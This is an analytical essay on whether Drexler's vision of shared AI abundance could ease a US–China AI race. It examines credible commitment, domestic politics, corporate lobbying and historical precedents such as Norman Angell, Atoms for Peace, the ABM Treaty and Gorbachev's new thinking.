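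- **The type shift problem.** A country's intentions can change, because new people take office or because overwhelming power changes the people who hold it.

Abundance makes the power shift problem worse. A government can back a promise with something valuable that it would lose by breaking its word. But Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. Suppose the United States, with an economy of about $30 trillion, put up a $1 trillion bond. The bond would be worth about 3% of a year's output now, but only about 0.003% after thousandfold growth, when losing it would hardly hurt.

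The type shift problem gets worse with time. Suppose Beijing trusts the current American president completely but thinks each election has a 10% chance of producing a president who would exploit dominance. Its confidence that every president will hold back is 90% after one election, 81% after two and 59% after five. In the earlier example based on Drexler's payoff matrix, each side needed to be 87% sure of the other, so Beijing would no longer be confident enough after the second election.

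Public promises are a weak remedy. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country that had achieved lasting dominance would not need their goodwill.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful than these difficulties suggest. An adversary may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States will be the one to get it. It may also expect any American lead to be temporary, in which case a promise has to hold only until the adversary catches up. Given this uncertainty, a modest increase in trust might be enough to avert a preventive war. Ending a race probably takes more trust, because a government confident enough not to start a war can still be too worried to slow down.

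Drexler would rather make intentions matter less. If each side could defend itself reliably, neither would have to guess what the other's next leader might want. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea called foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone. They consider the technical versions that might work best particularly speculative, partly because these depend on technology that does not yet exist. Until it does, a shared vision of the future would not remove each government's doubts about the other's intentions.

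### Allies and new roles inside the institutions

Drexler replies that institutions are internally divided, so a power that presses for cooperation will find some support inside its rival's government. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes one such division in the United States, where security experts were angry at President Trump's decision to resume sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. But they wanted a harder line than the president did. Divisions inside a government may therefore help advocates of racing more than advocates of cooperation.

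Drexler's reply has better support in *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence world. Lonergan and Jensen make the case for restraint. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, and that a gap between the two countries would matter only if it were large enough to endanger American territory. They would therefore rely more on trade and diplomacy and less on punitive economic measures.

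Drexler could hope to work with people who think this way. But Lonergan and Jensen also want the United States to seek global leadership in AI, and they favour lighter regulation so that American companies can grow. An official who followed their advice might build AI just as fast, even while fearing China less.

Drexler's other reply, on budgets and missions, is that defence contractors, intelligence agencies and military laboratories would find larger roles, because somebody would have to design and build defensive and verification systems on an unprecedented scale. The skills and factories developed during the race would carry over. This is a good answer to the fear that peace would put everyone in the defence industry out of work, since many contractors would be just as happy to sell interceptors as missiles.

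Shifting military spending toward defensive systems and inspections would leave some resistance and mistrust in place, even if the total budget grew. A bomber wing has no obvious place in a system of inspections, so its commanders and the legislators whose districts depend on it would still resist. Organisations funded to provide defence would still have an interest in describing the rival as dangerous, because they need a threat to defend against. And if factories can switch easily from offensive to defensive systems, the rival will worry that they can switch back.

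The order of events is also a problem. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler writes that massive defensive deployment, together with verification, could neutralise existing offensive systems. Those systems include the nuclear missiles each side uses to deter the other. If one side built such defences alone, its rival would see them as preparation for an attack. Drexler therefore wants both sides to deploy them together, which means most of the new work could begin only after an agreement. Before then, the security establishment would have to give up familiar programmes in return for a promise of new ones.

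### Telling coercive cooperation from coercion

Drexler thinks one side can pressure a rival government that won't change course on its own. In his example, Party A understands that both sides could be secure, while Party B is still committed to offensive dominance. A then presses B to accept an arrangement that would serve B's own interests. The pressure comes mainly from the dangers of the race and the quickening pace of AI development, but A also uses traditional diplomatic leverage. Drexler calls this coercive cooperation because A uses pressure to overcome B's internal obstacles, not to win concessions.

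He wants A to rely on warnings, in Schelling's sense, instead of threats, to make the pressure more credible and less provocative. A country's warning that it will defend its homeland, for example, is credible because fighting back would plainly be in its interest.

A warning is most convincing when the speaker does not control the danger. But A is one of the two powers in the race, so B can reply that A should slow down first. Schelling also wrote about brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately raises a shared risk to make the other give way. If A keeps racing while it warns B about the race, B could reasonably see this as brinkmanship. Drexler also says that if A armed faster after B refused, this would not be a punishment. But B would face the same weapons either way.

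B would learn more from how A behaves than from what A calls its policy. It could ask four questions:

1. Would the arrangement restrict A as tightly as B?
2. Would the pressure stop if B accepted?
3. Would A tolerate the same kind of pressure from B? Drexler says that B should be welcome to apply it.
4. Can B's own experts check A's claims about defence and verification? Drexler wants both sides to rely on open analysis for this reason.

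Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to want mutual security or dominance. If A would restrict B's access to chips in either case, B learns nothing about A's aims from the restrictions. But suppose A would be 80% likely to open its data centres to inspection first if it wanted mutual security, and only 10% likely if it wanted dominance. If A opened them first, B's confidence that A wants mutual security would rise from 50% to 89%.

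American chip policy does not meet these tests. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the United States has tried to limit China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support while building up its own AI capacity. The United States has not offered to lift the controls in return for mutual security, and it accepts no comparable limits itself. The policy was not an attempt at coercive cooperation, so it can't show that the idea fails. It does suggest how China might respond to pressure from a country that is ahead. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

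Visible pressure can also weaken the people Drexler hopes to find inside the rival's institutions. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a major AI conference opened in Shanghai. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening words about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Drexler recognises this risk and advises against a polarising or visibly confrontational stance. But it is hard to see how a government could put enough pressure on a great power to change its strategy without the public in either country noticing.

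### A deal that both leaders want

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, is the standard account of how domestic politics limits diplomacy. It describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains at the same time with a foreign counterpart and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would approve the win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

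For example, suppose countries A and B are negotiating how to divide the gains from AI. The table shows the shares for A that each country would accept.

| | Smallest share for A that A's side accepts | Largest share for A that B's side accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | 40% | 60% |
| Those who must approve at home | 55% | 52% |

The leaders agree on an even split, which both of them want. B's ruling party approves it, since the party would have accepted a share of up to 52% for A. But A's constitution requires 67 of 100 senators to approve a treaty, and the 67th most willing senator will not accept less than 55%. The treaty fails, even if 66 senators support it. Raising A's share to 55% would satisfy the Senate, but B's ruling party would reject it.

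Abundance can help only if the people who must approve the deal want a fixed amount rather than a percentage. If A's Senate demands 55% and B's party demands 48%, growth makes no difference, because the demands add up to 103% of any total. When the total is 1.5, those shares are 0.825 and 0.72, which add up to 1.545. If both sides held to those amounts as the total grew, 1.6 would be enough for both. Drexler's argument therefore depends on senators as well as presidents caring about how much their country gets, not only whether it gets more than its rival.

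An American president who wanted a treaty to ease an AI race would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later, with 48 votes in favour when it needed 67. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did over Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. But a successor can then abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. A deal made this way is easier to approve, but the other side has less reason to expect it to last.

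Putnam also noticed that domestic constraints can strengthen a leader's position in international negotiations. If A's president says that the Senate insists on 55%, B may concede a little more. But B can't easily tell whether the constraint is real or just a bargaining tactic, and it may start to doubt that the president ever wanted an agreement.

Putnam's main historical case supports Drexler. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil price rise. He found that foreign demands succeeded because an influential minority inside each government already wanted the policy for domestic reasons. Neither the minority nor the foreign pressure would have been enough alone. Drexler describes the same process, in which outside pressure helps sympathetic people inside the other government. However, the participants at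 Bonn were military allies who disagreed about economic policy. An official who sides with an ally's demands risks much less than one who sides with an adversary's.

### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

The politics of a deal also depends on who proposes it. People often say that only Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist, could have gone to China, because nobody would suspect him of weakness. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this idea in survey experiments comparing reactions to hawkish leaders, who tend to favour confrontation, and dovish ones, who tend to favour cooperation.

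The two researchers reported in Good Authority that making a peaceful gesture, rather than keeping to the status quo, raised public disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. When a hawk seeks peace, voters are more confident that the policy is sound, and they come to see the hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the peace gesture succeeded or failed.

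This suggests that advocates of abundance should try hardest to persuade hawks. Drexler first presented the idea to effective altruists, who were probably easier to convince but would suffer more politically for acting on it. Hawks, however, usually earn that reputation through years of confrontation, and voters tend to associate hawkish positions with strong leadership. The politician best placed to end a race may therefore be one who has gained from promoting the race and has less reason than others to listen.

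The rival may also see a hawk's peaceful gesture differently from voters at home. Because the gesture contradicts what he has said before, it can look like a trick. In later survey experiments, Americans were generally more willing to reciprocate a gesture from a foreign dove than the same gesture from a hawk, though they were reluctant to reciprocate either when doing so would leave their own country weaker. A hawk in Washington might win American voters' support for an agreement more easily than a dove would, but have a harder time convincing Beijing.

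None of these experiments offered voters large gains in return for conciliation. A president who could point to cheaper medicine or higher incomes might lose less than 12 points, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Groups that expect to lose

A country can gain from an agreement while some of its people lose. A group that receives 10% of national income and expects AI to cut its share to 5% would end up 25% poorer if the economy grew by 50%, but five times richer if it grew tenfold. Abundance on Drexler's scale could compensate almost anyone, but people often lose income well before the gains reach them. They also have to trust the government to pay them later, when they may have less power to insist on it because workers whose labour is no longer needed can't threaten to strike.

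Many people who fear losing from AI would want to slow the race. Lonergan and Jensen cite a projection that AI will displace 6–7% of American workers, who would have little reason to oppose a slower pace. Groups that have invested in the race are the most likely to oppose an agreement. Lonergan and Jensen report that in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion.

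Groups like these can have a large influence because their stakes are concentrated. Suppose an agreement were worth $100 billion a year to the American public but cost five companies $4 billion a year each. The public would gain five times as much as the companies lost. But each American would gain only about $300 a year, too little to make lobbying worthwhile, while each company would have $4 billion at stake and could easily afford lobbyists.

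### AI companies as power brokers

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined this kind of influence in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which looks at technology companies as power brokers in the US–China rivalry. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws largely on the paper. It traces how companies have used the race with China to win contracts and resist regulation:

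- In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition and similar technologies would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
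- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules.

The same language appears across the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google also presented AI as a matter of international competition in their advice on the plan. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. At one of them, Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Companies have thus argued against regulation both on the grounds that Chinese competitors might face fewer rules and on the grounds that China has too many. The use of both arguments suggests that some speakers decided to oppose regulation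 first and then looked for reasons.

There is strong evidence that companies have promoted the idea of a race and benefited from it, but it is less clear whether governments would have acted differently without them. China's own 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alarmed American officials. Officials also don't always believe what companies tell them. One who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

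Companies also want different policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided". The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and the Trump administration has moved towards Nvidia's. Both administrations said they were trying to win the race. Companies may therefore have more influence over how a government competes than over whether it does.

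Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article lists among the organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. The account may still be accurate, and it criticises people on several sides. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view, comparing the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits well on inside information, because officials have to ask the companies building superintelligence how close it is.

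Company rhetoric can also affect the other side. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Readers in Beijing may have seen it as a sign of American intentions as well as a contractor's attempt to win business.

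Companies' interests can change, however. In September 2026, several of the executives who had talked about a race called for slower development. If their companies all slowed down equally, none would lose ground to the others, and an agreement with China would threaten their business less.

### Politics in China

China has no opposition that could vote down a treaty its leader signed, and its legislature has never been an independent check on foreign policy. This probably gives Xi Jinping a larger "win-set", in Putnam's terms, than an American president has, meaning that he could accept a wider range of deals. He could also approve them faster. But it is harder for a leader to convince other countries that he will keep a promise when nobody at home can hold him to it.

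Xi also depends on the party leadership, the armed forces, economic ministries, provincial governments and companies to carry out his policies and tell him what is happening. These groups' interests differ, much as they do in the United States. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers because of American export controls, so some would presumably lose from a deal that brought Nvidia's best products back, while AI developers short of computing power would gain. The armed forces have the same reasons as the Pentagon to plan for the worst, and they have watched the United States restrict China's access to chips for years.

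China's economic planners may be the most open to Drexler's idea. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government has also not made a concerted effort to pool the computing power that a state AGI project would need. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and an official who thinks of AI this way already sees it as a source of growth that others can share.

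That official may still have no interest in a thousandfold expansion. China's planners appear to want help with slow growth and an ageing population over the next few years, so Drexler's larger figures might seem irrelevant to them. But some people in China aim higher. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of building AGI, and China's March 2026 five-year plan includes a cautious line about exploring ways to develop it.

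Public documents also do not fully reveal what the Chinese leadership intends. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public". Outsiders know little about what China's armed forces have advised, and a government racing in secret would publish much the same economic plans. If the public record is accurate, most of the beliefs that need to change are held in Washington. But American talk of a race could convince Chinese leaders that they have to join one.

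Chinese leaders also have to consider opinion at home, even without competitive elections. The party has told its citizens for years that the United States wants to hold China back, so a concession made under open American pressure would look like a humiliation. The same terms might be acceptable if Beijing could present them as its own initiative. Xi has already called for closer coordination on AI safety, so he could present an agreement as a continuation of that position. In Mattes and Weeks's experiments, a hawkish reputation protected American leaders who made peace, but the experiments tested American reactions, so it is unknown whether such a reputation would protect a Chinese leader.

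### When a leader's belief would matter most

Institutions and domestic politics limit leaders more at some times than at others. A leader's change of mind should have the greatest effect when authority is concentrated, when the leader is new, and when events have discredited the existing policy. All three conditions held when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

Trump allowed China to buy Nvidia chips that many security experts wanted to withhold. If a president can overrule the security establishment to help exports, he could presumably overrule it to reach an agreement with China, at least on matters that need no vote in Congress. Xi has even more freedom to overrule his own security establishment. With so much personal authority, the two leaders could change course quickly if both came to expect abundance and to doubt that either side could win. Their successors could reverse the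 change just as quickly, which is the type shift problem again.

New leaders are freer to act on new beliefs because they don't have to defend the old policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues note that who becomes president, prime minister or dictator "dramatically shapes" a state's foreign policy, in large part because leaders differ systematically. But neither the United States nor China is likely to have a new leader soon. The next American president takes office in January 2029, two years after Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible. Xi has led China since 2012, and the party congress due in 2027 may well extend his rule. Advocates could still brief likely candidates and their advisers beforehand, which would fit Drexler's emphasis on early preparation.

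When a policy is discredited, a government may look for alternatives, but the failure does not determine which one it chooses. Chinese companies have responded to the chip controls with more efficient models and better software. A president who concluded that containment had failed might negotiate or might impose stricter controls. The shocks that Chorev and Predd describe all discredited policies of restraint. Bush had planned to reduce commitments, Obama to leave the Middle East and Biden to stabilise relations with Moscow, but each ended up more deeply involved in conflict than he had intended.

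Drexler's strategy needs an event that discredits racing. A sudden Chinese lead or a Chinese cyberattack would probably do the opposite, because it would seem to show that the United States had not raced hard enough. An accident at an American laboratory that had cut corners to stay ahead would be much harder to blame on China, and officials looking for a new policy afterwards would have a reason to consider one that let both sides slow down.

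## Four earlier campaigns to change what leaders believed

Others before Drexler hoped that rivals would behave differently if they understood their situation better. Before 1914, the journalist Norman Angell tried to convince Europe's elites that conquest was no longer profitable. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower offered the world, including the Soviet Union, a share in the benefits of nuclear energy. In the 1960s, American scientists tried to persuade Soviet scientists that missile defences were dangerous. From 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev acted on ideas about shared security that some of his advisers had held for years.

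These campaigns offer a rough test of whether changing leaders' beliefs changes their decisions. For each one, we need to know whether leaders on both sides came to believe the message, what they then did, and whether they would have done the same without it.

### Norman Angell and the cost of conquest

Angell, whose real name was Ralph Lane, managed the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*. In 1909 he paid to publish a pamphlet, which he expanded the next year into *The Great Illusion*. His main argument, according to 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), was that if a German army seized all the gold in the Bank of England, Germany would lose "a thousand" times more than it gained, because the financial system that both countries depended on would collapse. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that he thought war was irrational but that mistaken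 beliefs could still cause one. People often misremember him as claiming that war had become impossible.

Angell's campaign had unusually strong support for a private effort. Vieira (2012), in *New Liberalism and the Edwardian Public Sphere*, reports that the book sold more than two million copies between 1910 and 1913. One admirer sent 667 copies of a favourable review to the House of Commons, almost enough for every member, as well as 611 to the House of Lords and 487 to members of the US Congress. The industrialist Richard Garton set up a foundation to promote Angell's ideas. Its members included former prime minister Arthur Balfour and Lord Esher, a permanent member of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning. The foundation organised lectures and a monthly journal, and supporters formed more than thirty study clubs in Britain, according to Peace News'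 *Stop the (First World) War*. *The Foundations of International Polity* (Angell, 1914) collects his talks to audiences as different as a military institute, British bankers and German universities.

The idea also reached policymakers. In January 1910 Esher told Angell that his book could be "epoch making", as Howard Weinroth records in *Norman Angell and The Great Illusion* (1974). Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, called the book "heavenly manna".

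The book spread much less widely in Germany, where it had sold 11,000 copies by June 1913, about 0.5% of the worldwide total. *Living the Great Illusion* (Pedersen, 2011), a review of a biography of Angell, reports that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace spent about $36,000 on cheap foreign editions that year and sent 2,000 German copies to professors. The Stratford Evening Post (1913) reported that Angell also hoped to interest German doctoral students and presented his work to them as scientific investigation, not pacifist propaganda. The German emperor sent him a supportive letter, but it did not commit Germany to anything.

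Some of Angell's British backers were conservatives who mainly hoped that Germany would read the book and build fewer warships. To reassure them, Angell promised not to cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until all sides accepted his argument. This was prudent, but a German reader could have set the same condition, and then neither country would have disarmed.

British planners also found a military use for the idea. They reasoned that if modern economies were so fragile, the country that controlled most of the world's shipping, insurance and telegraph cables could bring down its enemy's economy first. *The Fourth Fighting Service* (Connolly, 2024) describes how a committee under Lord Desart spent almost two years studying this. In December 1912 the committee recommended stopping all trade with Germany as soon as war began, and the government agreed.

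Esher, one of Angell's most influential supporters, sat on that committee. Listening to bankers predict ruin, he felt that "the virus of Norman Angell was working in their minds", although he thought very few of them had read the book. He used the fragility of trade to argue for peace, but also to argue that a blockade could deter Germany and keep a war short.

Historians disagree about how far this plan shaped British strategy. Nicholas Lambert considers it the cornerstone of British strategy for a war with Germany (his history of the plan is discussed in Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, 2014, *H-Diplo Roundtable Review, Volume XV, No. 18*). *Failing to Prepare for the Great War* argues that Britain had no grand strategy before 1914. Either way, the Desart committee's recommendation shows that officials could accept much of Angell's economics without accepting his politics.

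His warning about finance came true in the last week of July 1914, when every major stock exchange in the world closed. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wondered whether staying out of the war might be the only way to save European credit. But on 3 August he told Parliament that Britain would suffer terribly whether it fought or stood aside. The prospect of loss gives a government no reason to choose peace if it expects to suffer the loss anyway. Abundance likewise gives it no reason to share if it expects to have abundance without sharing.

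Angell spent eight days campaigning for British neutrality, but Britain declared war on 4 August. His Neutrality League had raised £2,300 in three days and handed out half a million leaflets on 2 and 3 August, according to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*.

Angell later wrote that his argument "failed to influence policies to any visible extent". Vieira thinks this is the wrong standard, because Angell mainly wanted to improve public debate, and did. That is a fair defence of Angell, but it doesn't help Drexler, who needs governments to act differently. Pedersen suggests that the book appealed to well-placed internationalists because it matched their hopes and interests. If so, many buyers already wanted to agree with it, so its sales don't show how many minds it changed.

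Historians' explanations of the war give little reason to think Angell's argument could have prevented it. Fritz Fischer held Germany mainly responsible and cited a government memorandum of September 1914 that planned annexations and a central European economic bloc under German leadership. On this view, the people who most needed to accept that conquest didn't pay had not done so. Christopher Clark instead describes Europe's leaders as sleepwalkers who stumbled into war. If so, they might not have stopped even if they had better understood what conquest was worth.

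Angell's theory also had a weakness that Drexler's shares. Both are meant to discourage attack, but they also weaken the case for resisting it. Angell argued that a country gains nothing by taking territory, because wealth belongs to individuals. The encyclopedia entry points out that a country would then lose nothing by surrendering territory, whereas defending it would be costly. In the earlier example of A and B, thousandfold growth likewise meant that B gained by giving in.

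### Atoms for Peace and the promise of plenty

Eisenhower's offer is the closest precedent for a promise of abundance. Shortly before his election in November 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen device as powerful as 10 million tons of TNT, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace*. A panel of government advisers on disarmament then urged more openness about nuclear weapons. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) explains that the panel feared one side might start a war to stop the other from building a "knockout blow" stockpile, and find it was too late. People now have a similar fear about a decisive lead in AI.

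On 8 December 1953, in *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech*, the president told the United Nations that everyone shared the danger and that any hope "should be shared by all". He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissile material to an international agency. The agency would use it for medicine, farming and, above all, supplying "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". Material given to the agency could not go into bombs, so he hoped the plan would also shrink atomic stockpiles.

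Both sides soon believed in the promise of peaceful nuclear technology. In June 1954 the Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid. That September, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Scientists from both blocs compared their work at a large public conference in Geneva in August 1955, so each government knew that the other took this promise seriously. In 1957 the two governments helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

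The arms race sped up anyway. Between 1953 and 1960, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to more than 18,000, and the Soviet one from about 120 to about 1,600.

One reason is that neither power had to give up weapons to get nuclear electricity. Drexler's argument depends on a race putting the gains at risk, but the arms race of the 1950s would have done so only if it had led to war.

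The offer also favoured the side that made it. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. For example, if the United States had enough material for 1,200 bombs and the Soviet Union had enough for 120, contributions of 180 and 60 bombs' worth would raise the American advantage from 10:1 to 17:1. Soviet planners could make the same calculation. When the IAEA opened, the United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union offered 50.

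The Soviet Union also had a technical objection. In 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pointed out that power reactors would produce material for bombs. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI has the same problem, since the capacity that would create abundance could also produce weapons.

Some historians doubt that Eisenhower was trying to end the race. Song (2023) describes the speech as part of a public relations campaign to win support for a larger nuclear arsenal. Nuclear Engineering International finds economic, political and military motives, arguably including a wish to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. If these accounts are right, Atoms for Peace is a weak test of whether a sincere offer would have worked. They also show how a government can use the language of shared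 plenty while it competes, and why a rival might distrust such language from the United States today.

The offer had more effect on other countries. According to the Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace*, they would receive nuclear knowledge, roughly speaking, in return for agreeing not to pursue weapons. Nuclear Engineering International calls this bargain the foundation of the system that still limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For these countries, the benefits did depend on restraint, and inspectors could check it. A promise of abundance might therefore help persuade countries behind in AI not to join the race, even if it does little to slow the leaders.

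### The scientists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Such weapons seem purely defensive. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limiting them at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defence was moral and offence was not.

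American scientists had come to the opposite view. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one of them builds defences that can stop 200. The other can restore its deterrent by adding 200 warheads, which is probably cheaper than building the defences, so the arms race speeds up. The defences also make a crisis more dangerous. They could not stop an attack by all 1,000 warheads, but if their owner struck first and destroyed 800 on the ground, they could stop the remaining 200. Each side would then have a reason to strike before the other.

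The American scientists took this argument to the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* assesses whether they succeeded, relying mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited informal meetings in between. Because the scientists had come to trust one another, the Americans could also argue credibly that limits would serve Soviet interests.

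The Soviet scientists had access to people in power. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* says that Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade their government. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence, and Soviet political leaders noticed.

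On the American side, supporters of arms control had influence inside and outside government. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. But American leaders did not all agree, and in August 1969 President Richard Nixon's missile defence programme survived a tied vote in the Senate.

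In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that banned defences covering a whole country and limited each side to two sites. They cut the limit to one site each in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

It is hard to say how much of this the scientists caused. Rani found very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Soviet leaders. The leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials, and they wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington. They may have concluded that the defences would never work, so they would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders still had hopes for the technology and that the scientists' argument was crucial.

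If there was a 50% chance that the argument was needed, and a 70% chance that leaders accepted it because of Pugwash, then there was about a 35% chance that the conferences made the difference. The 70% is a guess, but even at 100% the overall chance would be only 50%. That would still be an excellent return on a few conferences. Kubbig (1998) similarly finds that Pugwash was an important channel of communication but had clear limits. Historians also have Millionshchikov's report on the Soviet Pugwash group's work, but H-Diplo describes it as an attempt to justify continued government support, so he had a reason to exaggerate the group's usefulness.

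The treaty supports Drexler's method but raises a problem for his remedy. A small number of experts met repeatedly, trusted one another and had access to leaders, much as he recommends. But they taught that strong defences can make war more likely, and the treaty increased security by limiting defences, whereas Drexler wants both sides to build strong ones. He could reply that neither side would gain by striking first if both deployed defences together and those defences worked even against a full attack. His experts would have to explain to officials who learned the older lesson why this case is different.

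Even this success did little to slow the arms race as a whole. Both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, and Rani concludes that missile defence was something of a side issue.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

Gorbachev called his approach to foreign policy "new thinking". He held that no country could make itself secure by making its rivals insecure, that nobody could win a nuclear war, and that humanity's common interests came before class struggle. He concluded that Soviet forces needed to be only large enough for defence.

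He acted on these beliefs. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months, although the United States continued its own. In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating all land-based medium-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 people, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall.

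The historian Robert English traces these ideas back three decades in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000). After Stalin's death, a generation of Soviet intellectuals began to question the official picture of a hostile West. Many of them worked in research institutes or Communist Party departments, where they read foreign books and met foreigners. They had little influence on policy for most of that time, but Mikhail Gorbachev listened to them after he came to power in 1985.

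Evangelista gives more weight to contacts between scientists. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme promoted "common security" in 1982, and one of its members, Georgy Arbatov, advised Soviet leaders. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange for American scientists to set up seismic monitors near the main Soviet test site in 1986. This showed that the two sides could verify a test ban. Soviet scientists also argued that their country could defeat President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences cheaply. Their argument made it easier for Gorbachev, in February 1987, to stop demanding limits on those defences as a condition of a deal on medium-range missiles.

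Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put much more weight on economic decline. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01), they argue that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the contest. Its growth had slowed since the 1970s, while defence may have taken 15–20% of its output. It also had to support its allies and was cut off from the international networks of companies that increasingly produced new technology. They found that many conservatives and military officers also came to accept that the country had to retrench. On this account, new thinking appealed to Soviet leaders because it justified a retreat they needed to make anyway.

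English replied in 2002 that decline did not determine what Soviet leaders would do about it. They could have demanded more discipline at home and continued a cheaper version of the rivalry, as many conservatives preferred. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that ideas can matter, but scholars can't treat them as a separate cause if decline made them attractive.

Both accounts probably explain part of what happened. The slowdown was already visible under Leonid Brezhnev, who kept the military budget high, so decline did not determine the timing. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s and its government went on to build nuclear weapons, so decline does not always lead to conciliation. But it is hard to imagine Gorbachev giving up so much if the Soviet economy had been thriving. Decline seems to explain why he wanted to end the contest, and new thinking seems to explain why he was willing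 to end it so quickly and on such unequal terms.

Gorbachev also expected to gain from ending the rivalry, because he wanted to move resources from weapons to the civilian economy. In April 1987 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, showed him charts of the future world economy and argued that closed societies would fall behind in an age of information. The prosperity Shultz described was modest compared with what Drexler describes, but the Soviet Union could not fully benefit from it while the confrontation lasted.

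American leaders came to believe Gorbachev only gradually. Reagan shared his fear of nuclear war, but their 1986 summit in Reykjavik failed because Reagan would not limit his missile defence programme. By 1988 Reagan was saying his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. His successor, George H. W. Bush, still paused for months in 1989 to review whether Gorbachev's policies would last.

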